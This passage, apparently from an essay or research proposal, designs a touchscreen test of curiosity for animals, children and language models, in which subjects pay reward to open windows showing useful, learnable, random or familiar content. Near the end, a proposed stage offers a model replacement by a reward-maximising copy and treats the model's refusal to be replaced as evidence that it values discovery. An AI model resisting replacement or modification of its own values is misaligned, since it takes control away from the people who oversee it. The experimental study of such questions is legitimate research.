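| Crafter | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| Potions | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Partly |

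The tests in which subjects most clearly have to give something up for information are mostly ones where the information might be useful. When it is useless, they can usually look without giving anything up. The gambles that monkeys and people played required players to give something up for useless information, but that information concerned only their own reward.

### A design built from the best parts

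A better test could run on a touchscreen, which many animals, children and computer-using models can operate. In each round, the subject chooses between two boxes, one of which contains ten units of reward, such as points or drops of juice. Before choosing, it can give up part of the reward to open one of four windows.

- The useful window shows which box is full.
- The pattern window shows an unfamiliar machine that follows a rule the subject could learn. The rule has nothing to do with the boxes.
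- The noise window shows random changes that nobody could learn to predict.
- The familiar window shows a scene that the subject already knows well.

All subjects would learn what the windows do by opening them for free in practice rounds, without anyone telling them to explore. Each session would have a new machine with a random appearance and rule, which limits how much earlier experience could help. Because the machine disappears at the end, learning its rule could never bring more reward, and a subject should be able to discover this after enough sessions.

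A subject that doesn't look will pick the full box half the time and get five units on average. With the useful window it can always get ten, so opening that window is worthwhile if it means giving up fewer than five units. The other windows are worth nothing. In some rounds a light would already mark the full box, making the useful window worthless too.

The three claims predict different results:

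- The weak claim predicts that successful subjects will open the useful window when its price is below five and stop paying for it when the light marks the full box. It predicts nothing about the other windows.
- The middle claim predicts that these subjects will also pay more for the pattern window than for the familiar one, even after many sessions in which it never helped. If their drive rewards learning, they should prefer the pattern to the noise and lose interest once they have mastered the rule. If it rewards surprise alone, the noise should attract them at least as much.
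- The strong claim predicts that subjects who pay for the pattern window would keep their interest in it if they could remove that interest and earn more.

A single successful subject that never gave anything up to get useless information would be a counterexample to the middle claim, provided the researchers had tried several kinds of content. Apes showed little interest in an opaque cup, but chimpanzees watched videos of their companions, so the windows should sometimes show other animals as well as machines.

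It is hard to make a language model give up anything that matters to it for information. If the researchers tell it to earn as many points as possible, it disobeys them when it loses points by opening the pattern window. If they don't, losing points may not matter to it. They could partly avoid this problem by deducting the same number of points for every window. A model indifferent to points would still have to choose among the windows, and its choices would show whether it prefers new information to a familiar scene, but not how much it would give up for that information.

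Testing the strong claim requires an extra stage, in which the subject decides whether to keep its interest. Researchers could train a copy of a model to ignore useless windows, show the original how much more reward the copy gets, and let the original choose which version will continue. A model with only an urge to look should accept the replacement if it wants the extra reward, while one that values finding things out should refuse. An animal couldn't understand this offer. It could be given a button that removes the pattern window for the rest of the session, but leaving the button alone might mean only that it wanted another look.

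A model might also refuse because it learned from human writing that curiosity is admirable. The researchers should therefore repeat the offer with agents that were never trained on human writing, if they can build ones that understand the offer. If only the models trained on human writing refused, the most likely explanation would be that they learned to value curiosity from people.
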